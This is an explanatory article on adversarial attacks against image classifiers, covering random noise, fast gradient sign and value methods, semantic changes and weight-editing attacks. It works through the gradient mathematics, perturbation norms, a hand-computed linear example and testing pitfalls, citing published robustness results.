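# Semantic, Noise and Gradient-Sign (FGS/FGV) Attacks on Input Samples, and How They Differ from Attacks on Model Parameters

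## What an attacker can change: the input or the model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". The label depends on the picture's pixel values and on the model's parameters, which are the weights and biases learned in training and stored in memory. An attacker who can change either can make the classifier return the wrong label. An input attack (or sample-level attack) changes one input at the time of use and leaves the model unchanged. A parameter attack changes only the trained model's stored weights or biases.

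Most of the evidence on both kinds of attack comes from images, partly because they are easier to work with. Pixel values are more or less continuous, so attackers can apply gradient-based methods to them directly, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks. Text is more awkward because words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by an arbitrarily small amount.

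Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, also produces bad parameters. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019), a paper on covert changes to weights, therefore groups it with direct edits. But a poisoner needs access to the data before training finishes and relies on training to change the parameters. Here, "parameter attack" means editing a model that has already been trained.

### One loss, two gradients

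The classifier is a function f(x; θ), where x is the list of pixel values and θ is the list of parameters. The loss J(θ, x, y) is a number that measures how badly the model does on the picture x, whose correct label is y. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

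Training lowers J, averaged over many labelled pictures, by adjusting θ. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the attacker's problem beside the trainer's:

- training: choose θ to make J(θ, x, y) small;
- input attack: hold θ fixed and choose a small change δ to make J(θ, x + δ, y) large.

Both problems require a gradient, a list of the rates at which J changes as each number increases slightly. The gradient with respect to the parameters, ∇θJ, has one entry for each weight and bias, and the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, has one for each pixel value. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, can compute either. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) gets the input gradient by adding one line to ordinary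 training code so that PyTorch computes a gradient for the image. A one-step attack on an image therefore takes roughly as much computation as one training step on that image.

For a linear model the two gradients fit on a line each. Let the score be s = w·x, the sum of every pixel times its weight, and let a positive score mean the correct class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use the logistic loss for this case, which here is J = log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Differentiating gives

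- ∇ₓJ = −c·w
- ∇wJ = −c·x

where c = 1/(1 + eˢ) is a positive number below one. To raise the loss by changing the picture, an attacker pushes each pixel against the sign of its weight. To raise it by changing the model, the attacker pushes each weight against the pixel that it multiplies. A deep network has no formula this short, but it has the same pair of gradients.

Gradient-guided parameter attacks therefore do the reverse of training, changing the weights to increase the loss. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) take the gradient of the loss with respect to the individual stored bits of the weights, and describe the mechanism as similar to the best-known input attack. An input attack needs ∇ₓJ for only one picture, because it only has to make the model fail on that picture. A changed weight affects every later input, so Rakin and colleagues compute their gradient over a batch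 of 128 pictures for CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and 256 for ImageNet (a much larger set with 1,000 classes). They don't need correct labels for the batch, because they use the undamaged model's own outputs as the targets and push the damaged model's outputs away from them.

### Adversarial examples, targeted and untargeted

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), defines it as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a person. The altered input x′ must lie within a small distance ε of the original x, and the model must give the two different labels. The difference η = x′ − x is the perturbation.

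The formula leaves out the correct label, so a tester has to add it. If the model was already wrong about x, changing its answer may correct the mistake. Inkawhich handles this by not attacking misclassified images and counting them as errors. The handwriting model in the tutorial classifies 9,873 of 10,000 test images correctly before any attack, so the other 127 count as errors at every attack strength. This gives accuracy under attack in the usual sense, which is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Dividing by 9,873 instead gives a slightly higher number for the same model.

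An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a label the attacker chose beforehand. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the difference with face recognition, where someone avoiding recognition can pass for anybody else but an impostor has to pass for a particular authorised user. The untargeted attacker raises the loss J for the correct label y, and the targeted attacker lowers J for the chosen label. With only two classes, the two attacks are the same because there is only one wrong label.

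The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters a good deal when there are many classes. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change a label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute. This counts as a success, though it would harm hardly anyone. A targeted attack that makes a model label a dog as an aeroplane is harder to achieve and more alarming, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states which kind of attack produced it.

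Parameter attacks divide in the same way. Rakin and colleagues aim to collapse the model's overall accuracy, whereas *Fault Sneaking Attack* describes a method for choosing which labels the model assigns. Neither attack produces adversarial examples, because the damaged model misclassifies ordinary pictures.

### What the attacker can read and what the attacker can write

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs.

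Authors disagree about what else "white-box" includes. NIST uses it to mean full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who has the parameters but has never seen the training data. Rakin and colleagues assume that same attacker but call the attack white-box. The narrower definition, access to parameters and gradients, is the useful one for testing because gradient attacks on inputs need that access.

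*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) divides black-box attackers into those who see the model's scores or probabilities and those who see only the final label. An attacker with scores can change the input, see how the probability of the correct class moves, and choose the next change accordingly. An attacker with only labels usually starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original image, keeping it misclassified. This takes a very large number of queries. An attacker can also train or steal a substitute model and use its gradients to craft an attack. If the attack also works on the original model, it is said to transfer.

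A white-box attacker can read the model but cannot necessarily change it. In the threat model of Yuan and colleagues, the attacker may know the architecture and every parameter, yet may alter only the input data, and only after training has finished. If a company publishes the weights of its classifier, anyone can compute gradients on a private copy and use them to craft inputs for the company's service, but publishing the weights does not let anyone change the copy that runs on the company's machines. The attack of Rakin and colleagues requires read access to find the vulnerable bits and write access to flip them.

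NIST and Wiyatno and colleagues both defend white-box tests as a measure of the worst case, though the tests may seem unfair to the defender because outsiders rarely have the weights. A model that resists attacks only because the attacker lacks its gradients may become vulnerable if someone leaks the weights or trains a good substitute.

An attacker can change the input before or after preprocessing. A deployed classifier usually sits behind a camera and some preprocessing, while most published attacks alter the array of numbers that goes straight into the network. Khalid and colleagues tested the more realistic case, in which the attacker can reach the picture only before a smoothing filter. The filter made all four of the gradient attacks they tested much less effective, but those attacks did not take the filter into account, so the result applies only to attackers who haven't prepared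 for it. Two tests with the same model, attack and strength can disagree because one tester perturbed the picture before the filter and the other after it.

### Norms and budgets

A test needs a limit on the size of the perturbation, or the attacker could simply replace the picture with a different one. The limit is the budget, written ε, and it means little without the norm in which someone measured it. Two norms cover most of the literature:

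- The L∞ norm is the largest change made to any single pixel.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

Each pixel in a colour image has three values, and both norms treat every value separately. If an attack changes three values by 0.1, −0.3 and 0, the perturbation has an L∞ norm of 0.3 and an L2 norm of about 0.32.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify L∞ by noting that digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should therefore not respond to changes smaller than that, however many pixels they affect. Budgets used in practice are well above this limit; 8/255, for instance, is eight steps of the 8-bit scale. For MNIST's handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues go as high as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, reasoning that each pixel is more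 or less "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still easily read the altered digits. Choosing a budget requires judgement about the data, and one that suits digits may be far too large for photographs.

To convert between the norms, suppose an attack changes each of n values by exactly ε. The squared changes sum to nε², so the L2 norm is ε√n. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing each value by 8/255, or about 0.0314, gives an L2 norm of 0.0314 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.

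An attacker who stays within an L∞ budget of 8/255 can change the input by an L2 distance of at most 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 also permits changes that the L∞ budget rules out, such as moving three of the 3,072 values all the way from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest untouched, because √3 ≈ 1.73. A model that holds up under the L∞ budget may therefore still fail under the L2 budget.

Differences in units make perturbation sizes harder to compare than differences in norms do. Szegedy and colleagues report distortion as a root mean square, which is the L2 norm divided by √n. For a small network on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, they report 0.063, which is an L2 norm of about 1.76. Goodfellow and colleagues give 0.007 as the size of one 8-bit step for a network that rescales its inputs, but the same step would be 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*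 (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) uses pixel values from 0 to 255.

Rescaling can also make a test misleading without causing an error message. Many programs subtract a mean from the pixels and divide by a standard deviation before the network receives them. For MNIST that standard deviation is 0.3081, so a tester who adds a perturbation of 0.1 after this step changes the original pixel values by only about 0.03, and the model will seem more robust than it is. Inkawhich undoes the rescaling, perturbs the image, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, and rescales it again.

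Neither L∞ nor L2 measures how different two pictures look to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes the values a great deal along every sharp edge, but hardly anyone will notice. Rozsa and colleagues make this criticism and propose replacing the norms with a score that aligns the two pictures before comparing their structure. Most tests have still used L∞ and L2 because they are easy to compute and enforce.

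Parameter attacks also have budgets, but these are measured in different units. Rakin and colleagues count flipped bits, while *Fault Sneaking Attack* describes an attack that can limit either the number of parameters changed or the L2 norm of the change.

### The kinds of attack and when they appeared

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. Spammers padded their messages with extra characters and innocent words, and in 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others analysed the contest between spammers and filters as a game. Battista Biggio and others later used gradients to attack several kinds of model, including a neural network, though according to Yuan and colleagues a person could easily tell the altered digits from the originals.

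The 2013 result of Szegedy and colleagues was surprising because the changes were so hard to see. For each picture they searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they tried. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that the authors had trained separately, some of them on a different half of the data. The search was slow, however, since it solved a fresh optimisation problem for each picture. Faster and simpler methods followed, and then attacks that dropped the requirement of a small change or left the picture alone altogether:

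- A noise attack adds a random perturbation, drawn without using the model's gradient; Szegedy and colleagues already used Gaussian noise in 2013 as a yardstick for their own perturbations.
- Fast gradient sign (FGS, also FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes one step in which every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.
- Fast gradient value (FGV), from Rozsa and colleagues in 2016, takes one step along the raw gradient, so that pixels with more influence on the loss move further.
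- A semantic attack alters something visible, such as colour or brightness, perhaps by a large amount, and leaves the object recognisable; Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, introduced the idea with photographic negatives.
- A parameter attack alters the stored weights or biases, as Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) did in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*.

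*SNIFF* (2020), a paper on reverse engineering networks by inducing faults in them, calls the work of Liu and colleagues the seminal one on deliberate faults and summarises its two methods. The single bias attack changes one bias value, in the output layer or a hidden layer, until the model misclassifies. The gradient descent attack works much like FGS but changes the model's internal parameters instead of the input image. It came three years after FGS and derives fairly directly from it, using the gradient with respect to the parameters (∇θJ) instead of the input (∇ₓJ).

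An attacker needs the gradients of the model, or of a substitute model, to use FGS or FGV. Adding noise requires only the ability to submit an input. Hosseini and colleagues stress that the same is true of negative images, which anyone can produce by replacing each pixel value v with 1 − v.

### The running example

The differences between these attacks are easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. A linear classifier is best because FGS then gives the most damaging perturbation within its L∞ bound, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, whereas on a deep network it only approximates that perturbation.

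The running example is a classifier for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so the input x has 10,000 values, each between 0 and 1. The classifier uses its weights w to compute the score w·x. A positive score means the correct class, and a negative score means the wrong one. Of the 10,000 weights, 100 are large (+1 or −1) and 9,900 are small (+0.01 or −0.01). Each group is half positive and half negative, so the weights sum to zero. The image under attack has a score of +1.5, and its pixels sum to 5,000, an average of 0.5.

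The absolute values of the weights sum to ‖w‖₁ = 100 × 1 + 9,900 × 0.01 = 199, and their L2 norm is ‖w‖₂ = √(100 × 1² + 9,900 × 0.01²) = √100.99 ≈ 10.05. Under an L∞ budget of ε, an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, which moves the score by at most ε‖w‖₁. Mądry and colleagues derive this bound. Under an L2 budget of ε, the limit is ε‖w‖₂.

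## Adding random noise to an input

Most noise attacks draw the random perturbation in one of four ways, shown here for a picture with n pixel values:

| Noise | Change to each value | Largest single change (L∞) | Typical L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | no fixed limit | σ√n |
| Uniform | any amount from −ε to +ε, all equally likely | ε | ε√(n/3) |
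| Random ±ε | +ε or −ε, on a coin toss | ε | ε√n |
| Salt-and-pepper | with probability p, a jump to the minimum or maximum value; otherwise none | up to the full range | depends on the picture |

The procedure hardly varies between them:

1. Choose a level (σ, ε or p) and draw the noise.
2. Add it to the original picture or, for salt-and-pepper noise, overwrite the chosen values.
3. Clip every value to the allowed range, 0 to 1 or 0 to 255.
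4. Submit the picture and record the label.
5. If the label is still correct, draw again at the same level, or raise the level and start again from the original picture.

*Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) recommends testing every model on the same noisy pictures, so that a lucky draw doesn't favour one of them. Saving the pictures as JPEG files can also change the results. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found that an ImageNet model had 57% accuracy when they added severe Gaussian noise in memory, but 10% on a published set of pictures with the same noise saved as JPEGs. People can barely see the compression artefacts that caused the difference.

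Random noise is worth running before any other attack because it uses no gradient, so a fault in the gradient code can't affect the result. It also sets a baseline for directed attacks. Random ±ε noise is the natural comparison for FGS, because both change every pixel by ε and differ only in how they choose the signs. If FGS does no better than random signs at the same ε, the tester should suspect a bug or useless gradients before concluding that the model is robust.

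### Why noise is weak in high dimensions

If the boundary between two labels is roughly flat near a picture, only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings the picture closer to it. In d dimensions, typically only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length is perpendicular to the boundary, so random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

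*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived this factor for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to curved boundaries and to partly random attacks, in which the attacker draws m random directions and then searches for the shortest combination of them that changes the label. The length of that combination is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. With m = 1 the attack is pure noise, and with m = d it is an unrestricted worst-case search.

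Searching over even a small fraction of d random directions greatly shortens the perturbation needed. If m = 0.01d, the factor is √100 = 10. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so a perturbation in a single random direction must be about 388 times as long as the shortest one, while a search over 1,505 random directions needs one only 10 times as long, which may still be too small for a person to notice.

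For a curved boundary, the result depends on a limit on the curvature κ. To define it, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest possible ball against the boundary on either side, find the point where that ball is smallest, and take κ as one divided by its radius. The condition is

κ × (distance to the boundary) ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/d),

where ζ₂ is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds and much larger when m = 1. It applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes and ignores the sharp corners where several classes meet. The limit tightens as m shrinks, so pure noise needs the flattest boundary of all. κ is hard to measure in a real network. From two-dimensional slices of one network's boundaries, the authors estimated that the condition held with m at about a thousandth of d.

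They also checked the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset by dividing the measured distance by the predicted one and averaging over 1,000 pictures. With m at a hundredth of d, the average ratio was between 1.04 and 1.10, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The ratio varied more across individual pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the small network on MNIST.

That check did not cover pure noise, where the theorem is much less precise. At δ = 0.05, the value used for illustration, its constants allow the required length to be anywhere from about 0.3 to 33 times √d times the distance. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested the pure-noise case by measuring the smallest noise level at which 1.5% of draws changed the label. They fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier and reused it unchanged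 for VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network. The formula closely predicted the network's noise tolerance on 200 pictures.

### Noise in the running example

The running example has 10,000 pixels, a score of +1.5 and weights with an L2 norm of 10.05. Adding +0.01 or −0.01 at random to each pixel raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, and most of these changes cancel. The total change averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × 10.05 ≈ 0.10. To change the label, the noise has to lower the score by 1.5, which is about 15 standard deviations. The chance of that is below one in 10⁴⁸ per draw, so even repeated attempts are almost certain to fail. Uniform noise between −0.01 and +0.01 changes the score even less, with a standard deviation of 0.058.

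The L2 distance from the picture to the boundary is 1.5/10.05 ≈ 0.149. By the √d rule, the distance along a typical random direction is √10,000 × 0.149 ≈ 14.9. This is only a rough scale, because the distance varies widely between directions. If the attacker can move either way along the line, the distance is more than about 22 for half of all directions and less than 7.6 for one in twenty.

An L2 norm of 14.9 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels changes each pixel by about 0.149, which anyone would see. Random noise of ±0.149 per pixel changes the score by an amount with a standard deviation of 1.5, so it fools the classifier on about 16% of draws if clipping removes little of the noise.

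The gap between noise and a directed attack is smaller when measured in L∞. A perturbation with every sign correct needs 1.5/199 ≈ 0.0075 per pixel, about a twentieth of the 0.149 needed with noise. Franceschi and colleagues show that this ratio depends on the weights through ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which here is 199/10.05 ≈ 19.8. For weights pointing in a random direction, it would be about 80. The running example has a smaller ratio because 100 of its pixels carry nearly all the influence, so fewer pixel changes cancel each other. If a classifier used only one pixel, coin-toss noise would have the right sign half the time and be almost as dangerous as a directed attack.

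### A single draw and the worst of many draws

If each random draw of noise changes the label with probability μ, then at least one of k independent draws changes it with probability 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. In one example from Ford and colleagues, 0.1% of Gaussian perturbations caused an image of a panda to be classified as a miniature poodle. A tester who draws once will almost certainly record this image as robust, but an attacker who can draw 2,000 times has an 86% chance of changing the label.

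Testing each picture with one random draw of noise estimates how often ordinary sensor noise will cause an error. Testing each picture with many draws and keeping the worst result estimates what a persistent attacker can do, but that result means little unless the tester reports the number of draws.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, used the worst of 2,000 draws. They took pictures that a gradient attack could fool, recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation, and then drew random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. For small pictures they trained networks to separate pairs of classes. These are the median shares of attackable test pictures on which at least one draw succeeded:

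| Random perturbations up to | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

On ImageNet, whose pictures have about 50 times as many values as CIFAR-10's, the 10-times noise succeeded on only 2.5% of attackable pictures for one network and 1.4% for another.

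The same work proves a bound for a flat boundary at distance ε from the input. If the noise is uniform over a ball of radius δ in n dimensions, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, that is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should succeed on at most 0.02% of pictures, but the measured rate was 40.57%. The boundaries may bend towards the pictures, or the gradient attack may have missed shorter perturbations, which would make the noise more than 10 times the true distance. Either way, the bound doesn't rule out noise attacks on small pictures.

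### Noise tests of commercial image services

Noise can still defeat a real system if the attacker is allowed to add a lot of it. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested Google's image-labelling service through its public website in April 2017. They started with 5% salt-and-pepper noise and raised the level by 5 percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. On 100 ImageNet pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average and never more than 35%. For example, the service labelled a picture of a teapot "Biology" at 10% noise. On 40 photographs of faces, the service stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8% noise. Gaussian noise also defeated the service.

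The noise was heavy, though people could still recognise the pictures. The formula in that paper treats red, green and blue separately, so a density of 14.25% alters at least one colour in about 37% of the pixels if the noise is drawn independently for each colour. A noise filter in front of the service restored most of the original labels, but the attack was not designed to get past a filter.

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, reported success rates near 100% for Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise (at a density of only 1% to 4%) against Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and about 50% against Amazon. Their criterion for success was much easier to meet, so these rates don't mean that Google's service had become weaker since 2017. The top label for a picture of a cat only had to be something other than "cat". By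 this criterion, Microsoft's service failed on 42 of the 100 cat pictures before any noise was added.

Their Gaussian noise levels are also hard to reproduce. They call the level a variance but square it in the formula, so the weakest setting, 0.05, could mean a standard deviation of 0.05 or √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

Later tests suggest that Google's services improved. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) describes the labelling service as more robust to perturbations than before, although rotating a picture could still change its labels. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) sent about five million pictures, nearly all corrupted, to face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google's detector handled noise best, and Microsoft's did especially poorly on it. The researchers suggest that Google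 may filter noise before detection, but they couldn't see inside the service. They counted an error whenever the number of detected faces changed. Even the best combination of service and dataset averaged a 7% error across all corruptions, against well under 1% on clean pictures.

The commercial models of 2026 answer questions about pictures, so researchers now measure the fall in correct answers. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested spatial and physical reasoning with noise up to σ = 40, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale:

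| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 62.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 50.8% | 49.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the largest loss of the ten models in that comparison. Other questions and noise settings give larger losses. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), noise lowered scores by an average of 11.6 points for six proprietary models and 11.3 points for eight open ones.

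These drops can't be compared directly with the 100% success rate of 2017, because the tests measure different things. The 2017 attackers raised the noise on each picture until the service failed, whereas the 2026 tests use a fixed noise level and average the results over all the questions. A model that loses one point on average may still fail on nearly every picture if an attacker can keep raising the noise.

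### Common-corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks include noise as one type of corruption, along with blur, weather effects and compression, each applied at set levels. The best known is ImageNet-C, published by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich in 2019, which has 15 types of corruption at five severities each. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), the later ImageNet-C̄ adds ten more types and ImageNet-3DCC another twelve. The usual summary metric is the mean corruption error, which combines a model's errors across types and severities.

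Averaging accuracy over noise severities can hide a sudden drop, and testing only at low severities can miss it. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a crop disease classifier that was 99.57% accurate on clean pictures and 97.11% accurate at noise severity 2. Its accuracy fell to 67.33% at severity 3 and 20.16% at severity 5.

The strongest noise can remove the information needed to identify the correct label. *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian noise began to reduce the performance of CLIP, a widely used image model, at severity 3, and excluded severity 5 because the corruption often hid the object. Errors on such images are weak evidence of adversarial vulnerability, since a person might make them too.

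Large vision-language models tend to lose less accuracy. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that severity-5 noise lowered one model's accuracy on questions about pictures from 61.9% to 57.4%. With extra training to cope with corrupted image features, the same kind of model fell from 63.5% to 60.4%. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested GLM-5.3 with weak Gaussian noise (σ = 0.02) and measured a gain of 1.68 points. The confidence interval (−0.29 to 3.64) included zero, so the noise had no measurable effect.

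*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) compared the effects of noise and other corruptions on 11 open vision-language models. The models often performed well under heavy noise, but enlarging or warping a picture lowered their scores by up to 34 points. Mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered their scores by about 8 points on average. Good performance under noise therefore doesn't carry over to changes in pixel position.

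Saxena and colleagues also identify a problem with using accuracy alone to measure the effect of noise. On one set of exam-style questions, the model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the picture and only 7.1 points less without it. Noise can't do much harm to a model that barely uses the picture. They therefore divide the drop in accuracy under corruption by the drop from removing the picture.

The choice of training data can also distort the comparison. A model trained on the kind of noise used in the test may do well only on that noise. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) describes a comparison that guards against this by excluding the test's noise types from the training noise.

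### Do noise errors and adversarial examples have one cause?

Ford and colleagues argue that they do. In their view, a model that makes mistakes under noise must have mistakes close to the clean picture too, and an adversarial attack simply finds the nearest one. For a linear classifier the connection is exact. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the distance to the boundary is

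distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. So even a rare error under large noise implies a much smaller perturbation that also works.

In the running example, the classifier errs on 1% of draws when σ is about 0.064, and the formula gives 0.064 × 2.33 ≈ 0.149, the correct distance. But at σ = 0.01 a tester would never see an error, so they would have no error rate to put into the formula. To estimate the distance, the tester has to increase σ until errors appear.

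Real networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the distances to the nearest errors they could find by repeated gradient steps. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most points lay near the linear prediction. They also cite a theorem that, for any classifier, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error can't exceed −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The theorem covers only noisy pictures, so the argument for clean pictures depends on the measurements.

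Those measurements can be far off for a single picture. For the panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack got it labelled "miniature poodle" at 0.189. An untargeted attack got a different wrong label, "indri", at 0.024. A distance estimated from noise therefore doesn't rule out closer errors.

Defences provide further evidence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to fail because they only hid the gradients from the attack. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Training on adversarial examples, which does make models more robust to small perturbations, also helped with noise. But on MNIST, an adversarially trained model resisted small perturbations without getting better under noise. And on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast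 from about 85% to 55%, so any common cause doesn't extend to every type of corruption.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial task where they knew the true boundary between classes. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on pictures that people also found difficult, while adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are just more of the usual errors. But the results partly support Ford and colleagues, whose claim concerns errors under noise, because training with Gaussian noise removed most of the adversarial errors, and those that remained lay mostly near the true boundary.

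Sutton and colleagues found less benefit on CIFAR-10, where training with large random noise barely reduced vulnerability to attack and lowered accuracy considerably. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) instead describes a method that injects noise into the network's internal activations and shapes it according to how they respond to altered pictures. Of the natural alterations tested, only Gaussian noise gave robustness comparable to that from adversarial pictures. The link to adversarial robustness seems specific to Gaussian noise and similar disturbances.

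In high dimensions, a model can perform well under random noise and still be easy to attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a linear regression problem in which the gap between clean performance and performance under all but a small share of random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, while the gap between clean and worst-case performance does not. Errors under noise, however, are good evidence that smaller adversarial perturbations exist.

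## One step along the sign of the gradient (FGS)

Random noise of ±ε per pixel is a weak attack because about half of its signs are wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGS) uses the gradient of the loss to find the right sign for every pixel at once, so the same change per pixel raises the loss far more.

### Deriving the formula

For a small perturbation η, the loss is approximately linear in the input:

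J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·η, where g = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y).

The attacker can't change the first term, so the task is to make g·η as large as possible while keeping every entry of η between −ε and +ε. The product g·η is a sum, g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ, and the L∞ limit applies to each entry separately. The attacker can therefore maximise each term on its own. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. This gives the FGS formula:

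η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, or ε‖g‖₁.

The formula moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as one with a huge gradient, because an L∞ limit caps each pixel's change separately. An L2 limit caps the combined change across all pixels, so the best step follows the raw gradient instead. A pixel whose gradient is exactly zero doesn't move, because the sign of zero is zero.

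### The procedure

1. Put the model in evaluation mode, so that its layers behave as they do in use, and run the original picture through it (the forward pass).
2. Compute the loss for the correct label y.
3. Run backpropagation all the way to the input (the backward pass), which gives one gradient value for each pixel value.
4. Replace each gradient value with its sign and multiply by ε.
5. Add the result to the picture.
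6. Clip every value to the valid range, 0 to 1.
7. Round to values that the image format can store, and check that no pixel has moved by more than ε.
8. Run the finished picture through the model and record the label.

An attacker doesn't need to know the correct label if the model already classifies the picture correctly, since the model's own answer will do.

Testers sometimes skip the last two steps and record the label from the unrounded numbers in memory. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes a more careful test on four models that answer questions about pictures. The attack was designed to change a model's confidence without changing its answer, and it kept every pixel within both the budget and the valid range. The researchers stored the results as 8-bit images, ran each one through the model again, and found that 41 of 12,000 answers had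 changed.

Attacking pictures in large batches can also weaken FGS. Software libraries usually average the loss over a batch, which divides each picture's gradient by the number of pictures. In exact arithmetic this can't change a sign, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, and FGS doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is zero. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, tested four ImageNet networks with batches of 1 to 128 pictures and found that larger batches gave fewer successful attacks. The effect was smaller for L∞ attacks than for L2 attacks. In the worst case, an iterated L2 attack, the success rate fell from 94.54% to 85.47%. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the problem. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones weakened the attacks at every batch size.

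This error is most likely when the model is confident. The input gradient of the running example is −c·w, with c = 1/(1 + eˢ). If the score s were 20, no gradient value would be larger than about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The smallest positive number the usual 16-bit format can hold is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so every gradient value would become zero. FGS would then return the original picture, and a tester who didn't check for this would record the model as perfectly robust.

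For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t, computes the loss for t instead of y, and steps the other way:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)).

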